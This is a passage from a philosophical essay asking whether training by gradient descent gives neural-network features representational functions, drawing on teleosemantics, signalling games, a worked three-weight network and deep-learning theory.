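Ruth Millikan, who did much to develop teleosemantics, held that things get functions of this basic sort only if they belong to families whose members are copied from one another. Genes meet this requirement, but synapses (connections between nerve cells) don't, because a synapse that survives has no offspring. Garson and Papineau drop the requirement. Building on Garson's earlier work, they argue that a trait's function is the effect that helped it to reproduce, or simply to *persist*, better than others in its population.

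Garson and Papineau's example is a rat in a new environment that contains red things, which are edible, and blue things, which are not. One neuron in the rat responds to red things and another to blue things. Both have synapses onto a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The rat eats a red thing and gets food, then tries a blue thing and gets none, so its brain keeps the synapse from the red-responding neuron and eliminates the other. Garson and Papineau say that the surviving synapse now has the function of causing feeding, because causing feeding led the brain to keep it rather than the other one.

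Gradient descent arguably meets this standard if the population consists of the units inside one network. The units differ because they start with different random weights. Unlike the rocks, they also affect one another's prospects, because a unit that removes most of the error leaves little for the others to correct. Suppose a second unit in the camera network already adds 0.9 to the output when the lamp is on. The total is then 0.96, so the gap to the correct value is 0.04 instead of 0.94, and the slope for the first unit's output weight shrinks from −0.282 to −0.012.

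Gradient descent rarely removes the connections that lose out, but Garson and Papineau don't require removal. They also allow learning to strengthen one group of synapses more than another. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so connections fade unless the updates that reduce error keep strengthening them. Training then looks quite like a competition over which connections persist.

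Their second answer to the rocks example bears more directly on whether training recruits indicators or builds them. Some philosophers of biology hold that mutation creates traits and selection explains only why they survive. Karen Neander, another philosopher of biology, replied that this is true only of a single round of sorting, whereas the human eye is the product of many. Selection had to make primitive eyes common before later mutations could improve on them, so it helped to build the eye as well as preserve it. When rocks on a beach are sorted, later rounds don't build on earlier ones in this way.

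Garson and Papineau think that something similar can happen in the brain. When nerve fibres from a zebrafish's eye compete for sites in its brain, the winner can grow new branches and make new connections, which could then compete in further rounds. Gradient descent accumulates changes on a much larger scale, since each step starts from the weights left by the last. If selection can give an eye the function of seeing while building the eye, then we can't deny that features have functions just because training builds them.

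In the rat example, the synapse need not carry information before it affects behaviour. The first neuron responds to red things from the beginning, but both it and its rival also cause feeding from the beginning. The information has to be present while the brain selects between them, because if the first neuron had fired at random, the feeding it caused would have led to food no more often than the feeding its rival caused. This is close to the contrastive reading of Dretske's condition, though Garson and Papineau put the function in the behaviour first and derive what the synapse represents from it.

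### Shea: outcomes that feedback stabilises

A person playing a reinforcement learning game might earn points by pressing F on a keyboard when one picture appears and J when another appears. After a while, the person reliably presses F for the first picture. Shea explains this habit by the outcomes of earlier presses, without mentioning any population of rival habits, which makes his account easier for a neural network to satisfy.

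On Shea's account, an output is a stabilised function of a system if producing it has been systematically stabilised by contributing to evolutionary success, by contributing through learning to the system's disposition to produce it, or by helping an organism to survive. For the functions he uses to explain representation, Shea also requires the system to produce the output robustly, across a range of circumstances. A camera network is robust in this sense if it gives the right answer for pictures in different lights and from different angles, and not just for a single picture it has memorised.

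Learning from near misses can also give a feature a function. Shea describes an experiment in which people quickly touch a screen, gaining 100 points for landing inside one circle and losing 100 for landing inside another that overlaps it. An attempt that narrowly misses the target can make the next one more likely to hit it. Animals can also learn from bad results, as when a rat forced to swim learns the way to a hidden platform. So learning from errors doesn't disqualify gradient descent. An output of 0.06 was far from the target of 1, but training used it to produce a better output.

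Shea rejects theories on which a function is an effect that *would* be favoured in the future. Too many effects would be favoured in some circumstance or other, and a fact about the future cannot explain why something exists now. The calculation of a slope can help explain a weight's present value, even though the slope itself describes what would happen if the weight were slightly larger. The training program calculated the slope and changed the weight accordingly, so the calculation is part of the weight's actual history.

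Shea's example of a child who learns to clap suggests that engineers can choose what counts as an error without being the source of every function that training produces. The parent decides what to smile at, and the child learns to clap in ways that make the parent smile. Shea gives the clapping a function because of the child's own learning, and thinks that an explanation of the habit need not also explain why smiles are rewarding. Similarly, the engineers chose the error measure, but they never chose the unit that detects the lamp and usually don't know which one it is.

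Internal states are part of how the system achieves its outcomes. Shea describes a wheeled machine that moves along a line. One register, r, tracks the machine's position, and another, t, sets its target position. The wheels turn until t − r is zero. In one version, t changes to a new random value from time to time until the machine reaches a power source. Recharging then fixes t at its current value, so the machine returns to the power source whenever something pushes it away.

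Before that lucky trip, t was already steering the machine, although its value had nothing to do with where the power was. So on Shea's account, a system can use a state before the state carries the relevant information, as long as the information helps explain how the system achieves its outcome. This is a weaker demand than Dretske's, because chance gave t its value, recharging only preserved it, and nothing about the power source's location explains why t, rather than some other register, controls the wheels.

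### Millikan: what the user of a signal needs

When a honeybee finds nectar, it returns to the hive and dances, and other bees fly off in a direction that depends on the dance. On Millikan's account, what the dance represents depends on the bees that use it. Their flights succeed only if there is nectar where the dance directs them, so the dance represents that there is nectar there. In a network, the feature corresponds to the dance and the later layers correspond to the other bees.

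The same rule gives a different answer from Neander's for the rat that eats red things. As Garson and Papineau explain, a follower of Millikan would say that the synapse represents something edible, since that is what eating requires. Neander would say that it represents something red, because that is what the synapse is supposed to respond to. If the rat tries to eat a red plastic toy, the synapse has misrepresented the toy on Millikan's view but worked properly on Neander's.

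Millikan's rule requires the signal to match the world on the occasions that explain the user's success. It doesn't require the signal to have carried any minimum amount of information before it was used. A simple game shows one way a signal and its user could arise together.

The philosopher David Lewis invented signalling games to explain how words could get meanings by convention. Brian Skyrms later studied versions in which the players learn by crude trial and error. In the simplest version, a coin toss puts the world in state 1 or state 2. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. A receiver sees only the signal and does act 1 or act 2. Both players succeed if the act's number matches the state's.

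The players choose by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls marked A and B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls marked 1 and 2. After a success, each player puts back the ball it drew and adds another of the same kind. After a failure, they only put the balls back.

Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. The sender is equally likely to send A in either state, so neither A nor B carries information about the state. Suppose the first toss gives state 1, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws act 1, so they succeed by pure luck.

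The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two A balls and one B, so the chance of A is 2/3 in state 1 and still 1/2 in state 2. The probability of state 1, given that A has been sent, is

(1/2 × 2/3) ÷ (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 4/7.

Before the round it was 1/2. The receiver's urn for A has also changed, so the receiver's chance of responding to A with act 1 has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. The same success has therefore made A informative and changed how the receiver responds to it. The players' overall chance of success on the next round is 37/72, or about 51.4%, up from 50%.

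The information cannot explain that first change in the receiver, which happened before the information existed, but it can help explain the next one. If A comes up again, act 1 has a 4/7 chance of succeeding and act 2 has a 3/7 chance, so the receiver is now more likely to gain another ball for act 1.

Signal B, meanwhile, has become an indicator even though no one has used it. The sender now sends it less often in state 1, so the probability of state 2 given B has risen to 3/5. The receiver's urn for B is unchanged, with one ball of each kind. If the receiver goes on to learn to do act 2 when it sees B, it will do so partly because B already indicated state 2. This is much like the case of the rat in the Skinner box, except that here the indicator came from an earlier round of the same learning.

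*Learning to Signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) proved that, with probability 1, these two players learn to communicate. The sender comes to use a different signal for each state, and the chance that the receiver responds correctly approaches 100%. Which signal ends up with which state depends on early luck.

The proof is for two equally likely states. If one state is much more common, the players can settle into ignoring the signals. Suppose state 1 occurs 90% of the time. A receiver that always does act 1 succeeds 90% of the time. When the receiver sees signal B, state 2 is more likely than state 1 only if the sender sends B more than nine times as often in state 2 as in state 1. Until then, act 1 is the better response to both signals. While the receiver always does act 1, both signals succeed in state 1 and fail in state 2, so the sender has little reason to make them more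 informative.

Unlike a network, the urns contain real alternatives, and the players add balls according to what they drew and whether it worked, so it is easy to see this as selection. Gradient descent could instead adjust the probabilities directly to raise the average chance of success. The slope of that average with respect to the receiver's chance of doing act 1 on A is half the difference between the sender's chances of sending A in the two states. The slope with respect to the sender's chance of sending A in state 1 is half the difference between the receiver's chances of doing act 1 on A and on B. At the start both differences are zero, so gradient descent would not change the probabilities. After one lucky success both slopes are 1/12, and the signal's information and its use begin to increase each other. The small random weights that a network starts with take the place of the lucky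 success.

### Derived functions: what a mechanism passes on

Garson and Papineau explain what Millikan calls a derived function with the example of a chameleon that turns yellow when it walks onto a yellow leaf. Its ancestors may never have met that shade, in which case selection cannot have favoured it. Selection gave chameleons a mechanism whose function is to match their skin to whatever is behind them. This shade of yellow then has the function of hiding this chameleon on this leaf, because the mechanism produced it for that purpose.

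Some learning works in the same way. A dog that hears a bell before each meal comes to connect the two because its bell neurons and food neurons fire close together, whether or not the connection helps the dog. No feedback favours one connection over another, so Garson and Papineau trace the new connection's function to evolution, which gave the dog a mechanism for picking up regularities in its surroundings. Shea gives a similar account of babies, who prefer to look at faces and learn to recognise particular people, perhaps without being rewarded for it.

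This route would let a feature have a function even if gradient descent were not a form of selection. Engineers use gradient descent because it produces networks that do what they want. If that gives the procedure a function, a feature it produces can derive a more specific function from it. The feature need not have had competitors or carried any information before the network used it, just as the chameleon's yellow can have a function even if no earlier yellow was useful to the chameleon.

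But the function then comes from the engineers' purposes, as a thermostat's does, and Dretske was looking for functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes. The function is also likely to be vague. Shea points out that when learning produces a new association without feedback, evolution has given that association only the general function of tracking something useful. "Helping to lower the error" is just as general. A feature could have that function even if nothing in particular that it indicated led the network to rely on it.

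Selected functions can also differ from derived ones. Addiction is Garson and Papineau's example. Drugs such as cocaine release dopamine directly, so the brain strengthens whatever behaviour led to the drug, even though the behaviour brings no biological benefit. Garson and Papineau think it natural to say that this behaviour has the function of getting the drug. That function can't come from the normal learning system, whose job is to produce behaviour that leads to real rewards, so they conclude that selection within one lifetime can create functions by itself.

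Something similar can happen in a network. Suppose all the pictures with the lamp on were taken at night, and training strengthened a unit that responds to a dark window. If the unit's function comes from the engineers' purposes, it is supposed to detect the lamp and does so badly. But Dretske's condition supports deriving the function from what training favoured, because the unit gained control of the output by indicating darkness. On that view, the unit is supposed to detect the dark window, which it does well.

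### The dispute about language models

A language model learns from text, so it is less obvious what training favours its features for tracking. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some of a language model's internal states can nonetheless be about things in the world. They think this requires a state to carry information about something and to have a history of selection for carrying it. They describe training as "a form of selection – through learning" that stabilises the roles of internal states. Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious, calling it "less clear" that training includes the right kind of selection process. They suggest one could argue that it does, at least to the degree that other human artefacts undergo such a process, since engineers make many choices in building a model.

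Falling back on engineers' choice of model does not help much with Dretske's condition, because engineers select the whole model and usually know nothing about the feature in question. The argument from learning is more promising because gradient descent changes the connections of particular features.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function, which is to predict the next word or piece of a word, from further functions it might serve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Their main argument concerns fine-tuning, which follows a much longer phase of training on text. They imagine judges who mark the more truthful answer in each pair. Training then makes the marked answers more probable and the others less probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a later blog post with the same title that internal states that help produce true answers persist through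 this training because of the information they carry.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), challenges this claim. It argues that current language models have serious and neglected difficulties meeting the requirement of a selection history. It concludes that the features of a model trained only on text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe.

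The challenge is strongest where the judges are wrong. Suppose they compare answers to 1,000 questions and hold false beliefs about 50 of them. A feature that tracked the truth would match their choice 950 times, and one that tracked common belief would match it all 1,000 times. If both were available, training would favour the one that tracked belief. Judges may have instructions to reward truth, but gradient descent depends only on their choices. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects similarly that a language model's selection history is connected to the world through the human raters. He contrasts this with the animals for which philosophers developed teleosemantics, whose own feeding and fleeing connected them to the world.

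Shea's example of a clapping child suggests a partial answer. The clapping has the function of making the parent smile, and the child also learns not to clap at dinnertime. Any state the child uses to recognize dinnertime presumably represents dinnertime, even though the child learned only from the parent's reactions. Similarly, the function of a model's answers could be to please the judges, while some of its features represent the things the answers are about. This argument works best where the judges know the facts and different features would have led to different answers, and it doesn't help with the 50 questions the judges get wrong.

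The ICML paper's conclusion is also compatible with features having functions. If features represent word statistics, and representing requires a history of selection, then training must have selected them for tracking word statistics. The disagreement would be about which F a feature represents, as with the monarchs and viceroys. Doubting that gradient descent selects at all is a more radical objection, and it would apply equally to the camera network and its lamp.

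Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that training on text alone sometimes selects for tracking the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves from records of the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed a square's value along these directions, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

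These interventions are good evidence that the finished network uses information about the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière also make a claim about its training, that the directions emerged because they enabled the network to predict legal moves. This is plausible, since information about the board makes legal moves much easier to predict. But the same finished network could have come to rely on these directions in more than one way. The directions might have carried some information about the board before the later layers made much use of them, or the information and its use might have grown together from almost nothing, as with signal A.

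## A worked example of features and readouts changing together

Othello-GPT has too many weights for anyone to follow its training by hand, but in a network with three weights we can see exactly when the information appears and when the output starts to depend on it.

Suppose the lamp is on or off with equal chance, and write f = +1 when it is on and f = −1 when it is off. A radio next door is also on or off with equal chance, whatever the lamp is doing, and n = +1 or −1 stands for its state. The network receives both numbers and should output f. It has one feature, h, and one readout, v:

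h = w1·f + w2·n

output = v·h

So w1 is the feature's response to the lamp and w2 is its response to the radio, which is irrelevant to the task.

### How each weight changes

On any input, the network misses its target by f − v·h, which equals (1 − v·w1)·f − v·w2·n. The error is half the average of the square of this. Since f² and n² are always 1, and f·n averages zero,

error = ½(1 − v·w1)² + ½(v·w2)².

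The first term measures how far the output falls short of following the lamp, and the second measures how much the radio affects the output.

The slope of the error with respect to v is −w1(1 − v·w1) + v·w2². For w1 it is −v(1 − v·w1), and for w2 it is v²·w2. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope. If the steps are very small, training is practically continuous, and the weights change at these rates:

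- v changes at w1 − v(w1² + w2²)
- w1 changes at v(1 − v·w1)
- w2 changes at −v²·w2

One unit of time is then ten steps of size 0.1, or a hundred of size 0.01.

The first term in the first rate is w1, which equals the average of h·f and measures how much the feature moves with the lamp. This term makes the readout grow with what the feature indicates, while a subtracted term that depends on the feature's overall size slows that growth. The second rate is proportional to v, so the feature changes only to the extent that the output uses it, and not at all when v is zero. The response to the radio shrinks toward zero whether v is positive or negative.

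How much h indicates about the lamp depends on how we measure it. If w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 0.3, h can be 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 or −0.4, and each value reveals whether the lamp is on. By Dretske's strict definition, then, h fully indicates the lamp's state before any training. But to use this information, a readout would have to treat 0.4 and −0.2 as "on" and 0.2 and −0.4 as "off", and multiplying h by a single number v can't do that. A better measure here is the share of f's variance that the best possible v could capture, which is w1²/(w1² + w2²), or 10% for these weights.

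### When the information comes first

Suppose training starts with those weights, w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 0.3, and with v = 0. The initial rates of change for w1 and w2 are both zero, while v grows at a rate of 0.1. With steps of size 0.1, the first step moves v from 0 to 0.01 and doesn't change the feature. This is the order of events in Dretske's rat example. At the second step v is no longer zero, so the feature begins to change too.

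| Time | v | w1 | w2 | Share of f's variance the feature captures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.152 | 0.299 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.341 | 0.286 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.651 | 0.687 | 0.226 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.896 | 0.943 | 0.120 | 98% |
| End | 0.975 | 1.025 | 0 | 100% |

We can calculate the last row without a simulation. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solved this model exactly, for any number of inputs, in *Get rich quick*. They use the fact that v² − w1² − w2² stays at its initial value throughout training, which here is −0.1. At the end of training, w2 = 0 and v·w1 = 1, so v² − 1/v² = −0.1, which gives v = 0.975 and w1 = 1.025.

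If we freeze the feature and train only the readout, the readout settles at v = 1, almost the same value as before, but the output is 0.1·f + 0.3·n and 90% of the target's variance remains unexplained. So when both were trained, most of the improvement came from changes in the feature, and those changes happened while the output was already using it.

Larger starting weights bring the process closer to Dretske's order. If the feature's weights are multiplied by ten, to 1 and 3, and v still starts at 0, the readout reaches the best value for the untrained feature, 0.1, within about half a unit of time. The feature takes about 22 units to go from capturing 10% of the variance to 90%, compared with 3 units in the table. Kunin and Raventós's group describe this as a quick "lazy" phase, in which the feature barely moves, followed by a slow phase in which it turns towards the target. So the relative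 sizes of the random starting weights, which have nothing to do with what the feature is about, determine how much the training resembles recruitment.

### When the use comes first

Next, suppose the feature responds only to the radio, with w1 = 0 and w2 = 0.3, and has a readout of 0.1. It carries no information about the lamp by any measure, but it already affects the output.

The first step of size 0.1 lowers the readout slightly, from 0.1 to 0.0991, because the feature is only adding noise. The same step raises w1 from 0 to 0.01, because the network already uses the feature and would do better if the feature followed the lamp. The use therefore comes before the indication and creates it. At the second step the feature indicates the lamp a little, and the readout starts to grow. By time 2 the feature captures 55% of the variance, close to the 59% in the table, and training ends with v =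 0.980 and w1 = 1.020.

The two histories converge because, while all the weights are small, v changes at a rate of roughly w1, and w1 changes at a rate of roughly v. Their sum therefore grows in proportion to itself, while any difference between them fades. Both starts have w1 + v = 0.1, so it makes almost no difference whether the 0.1 was in w1, as information the readout didn't use, or in v, as a readout weight on a unit that didn't yet carry information.

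If we change the readout's starting value to −0.1 and leave the feature as it was, training ends with v = −0.980 and w1 = −1.020. The output is still correct because the two minus signs cancel. But because the readout started out negative, the feature has come to indicate the lamp with the sign reversed, and is high when the lamp is off.

An unfavourable readout can reverse what a feature initially indicates. Suppose the first feature again has w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 0.3, but v = −0.2. At first the feature is higher, on average, when the lamp is on. Since w1 + v is negative, training lowers w1 through zero, where the feature momentarily indicates nothing about the lamp, to about −1.015. The exact rule that Kunin and colleagues give in *Get rich quick* predicts the same sign. If an engineer draws small values of w1 and v independently from the same bell curve around zero, their signs will differ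 half the time, and v will be larger in magnitude in half of those cases. So the readout would reverse the feature's original indication about a quarter of the time.

Finally, suppose that w1 and v are both zero. All three rates are then zero, whatever the value of w2. The readout doesn't grow because the feature carries no information, and the feature doesn't improve because the readout doesn't use it. This is a saddle point, where the slopes are zero although the error is not at its minimum. The network leaves it easily because random starting weights nudge w1 and v slightly away from zero, and with w2 = 0.3 a tiny nudge to either one grows about 2.6-fold per unit of time.

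### Two features that both track the lamp

A network usually has several features that could do the same job. This one has two, both of which track the lamp perfectly and don't respond to the radio. The large feature is 0.1·f and the small one is 0.01·f. Both readouts start at zero, and the output is the sum of the two features' contributions.

A feature's contribution to the output is its response to the lamp times its readout. Let e be the part of the target not yet accounted for, which is 1 minus the sum of the two contributions. Each readout changes at a rate of e times its feature's response, and each response changes at a rate of e times its readout. Because e is the same for both features, the large feature's response and readout stay ten times the small one's, and its contribution stays 100 times as large. The large feature therefore ends up supplying 100/101 of the output, or about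 99%.

The two features were equally reliable, so the large one won because of its size. This is a problem for the contrastive reading, on which indicating the lamp should explain the win. One could dismiss the case as similar to the engineer choosing between two good thermostat strips, where nobody expected temperature to explain the choice. Joint shaping does not explain the result, because freezing both features and training only the readouts also gives the large one 99%.

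The problem is worse if the large feature is also less reliable. Suppose it is 0.1·f + 0.1·n, which captures only half the variance, while the small, perfect feature stays at 0.01·f. If the features are frozen, the small one eventually produces all of the output because only it can remove all the error, though this takes thousands of times longer than ordinary training. If the features can change, the large one still ends with about 99% of the output. It gains control while it is noisy, and then loses its response to the radio. When features and readouts change together, a feature can therefore gain control because of its size and become reliable only afterwards, whereas with frozen features reliability eventually determines which one has control.

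Indicating still explains some contrasts. A feature that responds only to the radio, however large, gains no control if its readout starts at zero and the other features respond only to the lamp. Indicating the lamp therefore explains why the winner, rather than a radio feature, gained control, but not why it beat a better lamp indicator. A readout changes according to how much its feature moves with the lamp, which depends on both reliability and size, and only reliability counts on the contrastive reading.

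Something like this happens in networks that learn modular addition, in which whole numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Such a network can arrange the numbers on a circle in many equivalent ways, each with its own frequency, which is the number of places moved round the circle for each increase of one. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that random starting weights contain all these circles faintly and that only three to five survive training. Across ten sets of starting values with 50 runs each, a circle's initial strength correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived. When they made one arbitrary circle much stronger than the rest at the start, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did.

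Since the circles are equivalent, there is little reason to think that the ones that survived indicate anything better than the others. But starting strength did not fully determine which circles survived. The strongest sometimes disappeared, and Ding and colleagues saw training restore circles whose strength they had set to almost zero.

In networks that classify pictures, the winning property may have had an advantage in information. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained networks on pictures in which two properties, such as colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. After training, one property was always much easier to decode from the network's activations than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, which is the same order a probe found in untrained networks. This fits the contrastive reading better than the circles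 do, if ease of decoding counts as a degree of indicating. However, a property that moves the activations more is also likely to be easier to decode, so size may have mattered here too.

### Training as many small recruitments

A defender of Dretske can reply that training consists of many small recruitments rather than one large one. Gradient descent computes each step's changes from the weights' values before that step, so no change is part of its own explanation. In the start where use came first, the readout grew at the second step because the feature already had a lamp response of 0.01.

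In that start, the readout grew from about 0.1 to 0.98, and the feature indicated the lamp throughout that growth. To test whether the indicating mattered, we can hold w1 at zero so that the feature never comes to indicate the lamp. The readout then halves in about 8 units of time and keeps shrinking towards zero. The feature would therefore have lost its control if it had not come to indicate the lamp, so it satisfies the counterfactual reading. Each increase in the readout also satisfies the softened priority reading, which requires only that the information come before the extra control.

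But the reply explains each growth of the readout by the response that came before it, and if we follow the chain back, we reach an initial readout of 0.1 that doesn't depend on any information the feature carried. The sign of this initial readout matters more than its small size, because Dretske asks why C is connected to M rather than to some other movement. In the start with the negative readout, the feature came to be high when the lamp was off because high values already pushed the output down. So the fact that a high value indicates that the lamp is off doesn't explain why it pushes the output down.

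How much this matters depends on what the indicating has to explain. The feature's sign is a matter of luck, like which signal goes with which state in Skyrms's game, and nobody thinks the signals in that game mean less because of it. But the feature tracks the lamp rather than the radio whichever sign it takes, so that isn't luck. Small recruitments can therefore explain why the network keeps relying on a lamp feature and comes to rely on it more, but not why this unit became a lamp feature or why it took the sign it did. A defender who thinks Dretske's condition covers only the link from C to M can accept the first gap, because on that reading the indicating doesn't have to explain C itself. The second is harder to set aside, because the sign is part of the link.

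### The same equations in deep linear networks

The three rates are a small case of the much-studied theory of deep linear networks. These networks have several layers of weights, but their units pass on their weighted sums without replacing negative totals with zero. A deep linear network can compute no more than a network with one layer, but it learns quite differently because its layers multiply one another.

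Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, broke the relation between a network's inputs and targets into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. For suitable starting weights, each mode has a strength a into the hidden layer and a strength b out of it. In suitable units of time,

a changes at b(s − a·b), and b changes at a(s − a·b).

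With s = 1 and no radio, these are the rates for w1 and v. Saxe and colleagues write that the two layers "cooperate with each other to drive each other to larger magnitudes". They also found that hidden units keep their starting proportions within a mode, so the large feature stayed ten times the size of the small one.

If a and b start out equal, their product u changes at a rate of 2u(s − u), which produces an S-shaped curve. With s = 1, a product that starts at 0.01 takes 1.2 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. If it starts at 0.0001, it takes 3.5 units to reach 0.1 and then the same 2.2. During the long flat stretch, the feature and the network's use of it are both weak, and each grows slowly because the other is weak. The time a mode takes is inversely proportional to s, so stronger modes leave this stretch sooner.

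Saxe and colleagues checked their curves against simulations with 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 properties generated from a branching tree. The curves were a good fit for linear networks that started from small random weights, and a reasonable fit for a nonlinear network. The researchers warned that the fit to the nonlinear network probably depended on the problem.

### Theories of nonlinear feature learning

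*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. At first all the units are dormant, so they have almost no effect on the output. Each unit's weights turn towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error. When the first unit grows large enough to become active, the error drops sharply, and the process repeats among the dormant units with the error that is left.

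Which unit becomes active first depends on each unit's utility, the average product of its output and the error that the active units leave. In the three-weight network, utility equals v·w1 at the start of training. It is zero if the feature indicates the lamp but has no readout, or has a readout but indicates nothing. A unit's size grows only when it has both an indicating feature and a readout, with matching signs. Starting size also matters, because a smaller unit has to accumulate more utility before it becomes active.

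The gradient reaches a dormant unit's incoming weights only through its readout, so the unit's influence on the output steers it towards a useful property even while that influence is too small to notice. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which uses the same framework, calls this influence "negligible". A researcher comparing checkpoints would find the information first and the use later, which appears to support the priority reading, although the use had been shaping the information all along. The framework is still partly a conjecture. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues proved that it matches gradient descent in one simple kind of linear network, but left a general proof open.

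Modular addition provides a nonlinear version of the two-feature competition. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with 512 hidden units to add numbers up to 22. Each unit's incoming and outgoing weights each start as a mix of waves of different frequencies, but by the end of training each unit has only one frequency. For a simplified network with small starting weights, they proved that which frequency a unit ends up with depends on how large each frequency's waves are at the start and how well the incoming wave lines up with the outgoing one.

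The second factor generalizes the condition that w1 and v have the same sign. It depends on both the feature and the readout, so it is not a fact about what the feature indicates. On this theory, we could not predict which frequency an untrained unit will adopt even from a perfect account of the information in it.

### Where large networks differ

The simple equations can predict a network's error well without describing its features. In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) built a model that starts with its readout at zero and reduces to the same pair of rates when the target is a single input. They had not rigorously derived the model from nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, and were surprised that it roughly predicted how the error fell in them. The model does not represent individual units specialising, yet it still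 predicted the error in an experiment where the units plainly did specialise. Dretske's condition is about particular internal states, so a good fit to the error is weak evidence about whether any of them meets it.

Specialisation also adds a feedback loop that the worked example lacks. Many nonlinear units output zero for some inputs, and an input can't change the weights of a unit that outputs zero for it. Different units therefore learn from different parts of the data, as the equations in Kunin and colleagues' *Get rich quick* show. What a feature responds to affects both which pictures can train it and how fast its readout grows.

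Gradient descent is less tidy in practice than in this example. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review many solvable nonlinear models and conclude that each captures part of the process and that no unified framework has emerged. Quantities like v² − w1² − w2² stay exactly constant only if the steps are infinitely small, and training on small batches of data makes them drift. When engineers train a typical network on all its data at once, the curvature of the error rises until it hovers near 2 divided by the step size, the point at which steps begin to overshoot. In the three-weight network the final curvature is about 2, so any step size below about 1 avoids overshooting.

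The advantage of size also depends on the training method. Many engineers use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slopes, so that weights with shallow slopes still move. In the extreme case, every weight would move by the same amount at each step, and the features that started at 0.1 and 0.01 would end with about 53% and 47% of the output, instead of 99% and 1%. Features still compete under Adam, however. He and colleagues used a version of it in their main experiments, and each unit settled on one frequency.

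A real network may also have too little data to learn the relevant features. The worked example averages over every possible combination of lamp and radio, but a real network is never trained on every combination of its inputs. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) derives a threshold for a class of networks with one hidden layer and many inputs. If the ratio of examples to inputs falls below it, the network does not learn the relevant features. A network may also lose features it has already learned. The weights in the three-weight network stop changing once the error reaches zero, but *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) describes networks whose early layers later lose structure they had learned. A feature might then gain control by indicating F and later stop indicating it.

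Depth is the largest difference between the worked example and a network with many layers. In the example, the readout is a single number, v. In a deep network, a feature reaches the output through later features, which have their own readouts and are also changing during training. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) calls this "feature-gradient co-evolution" and says that the theory is less complete for depth than for width. An early feature's link to the output can therefore grow or reverse because of what a later feature has come to indicate, even if the early feature has not changed.

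## Experiments that freeze features or let them change

In the three-weight network, which had only one feature, freezing that feature and training only the readout left 90% of the target's variance unexplained. But a large network starts with thousands of random features, so some might already be good enough, and training might only have to select them. Researchers have tested this by controlling which parts of a network can change during training. The main experiments date from 2008 to 2022 and mostly used image datasets that are small by today's standards, so their accuracies are a poor guide to current networks. Their comparisons still help separate what training can do with the initial features from what it can do by changing them.

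### Training only the readouts

Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, built classifiers from random features. Each feature depended on one randomly chosen input and was +1 if that input was above a random threshold and −1 if it was below. They then fitted the readouts without changing the features. On three datasets, these classifiers were almost as accurate as AdaBoost, which searches for good features one at a time, and between ten and a thousand times faster, but they needed more features.

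In one of the datasets, about 200 of the 223 inputs were irrelevant to the answer, so roughly nine out of ten random features responded to useless inputs. The method still worked, presumably because the fitting gave most of the control to the remaining features. Those features meet Dretske's condition on all three readings because they carried their information before they had any readout, gained more control than features that lacked it, and would have had little or no control without it.

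Even with frozen features, though, a readout can grow for a different reason. Suppose one feature is f + n, which follows both the lamp and the radio, and another is just n. The best readouts are 1 and −1, because (f + n) − n = f. The second feature carries no information about the lamp, but its readout is equally large in magnitude because the feature cancels the radio's effect. Dretske's condition might allow it to represent the radio, but it can't represent the lamp. So a feature that existed before training and now helps to detect F wasn't necessarily recruited for indicating F.

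Random features also become much less useful when stacked in layers. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) froze random weights in the first layers of an eight-layer network and trained the remaining layers on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. Some of this drop may be due to a failure of training rather than a lack of information, because the network with three random layers never converged. Yosinski's group also note that other researchers had done well with random features in smaller networks, and that different settings might have helped.

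### Lazy training

A network can also change all of its weights without changing its features much. Suppose a feature is w1·f, its readout is v, both weights start at 1, and the output is

1,000 × (v·w1 − 1)·f.

This output starts at zero and reaches f once v·w1 rises from 1 to just 1.001. Increasing each weight by 0.0005 is enough.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term lazy training for cases where a model learns while its weights hardly change. They show that this happens in essentially any model whose output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number. It also happens in extremely wide networks with standard random starting weights, because so many units contribute to the output that each one's weights hardly need to change.

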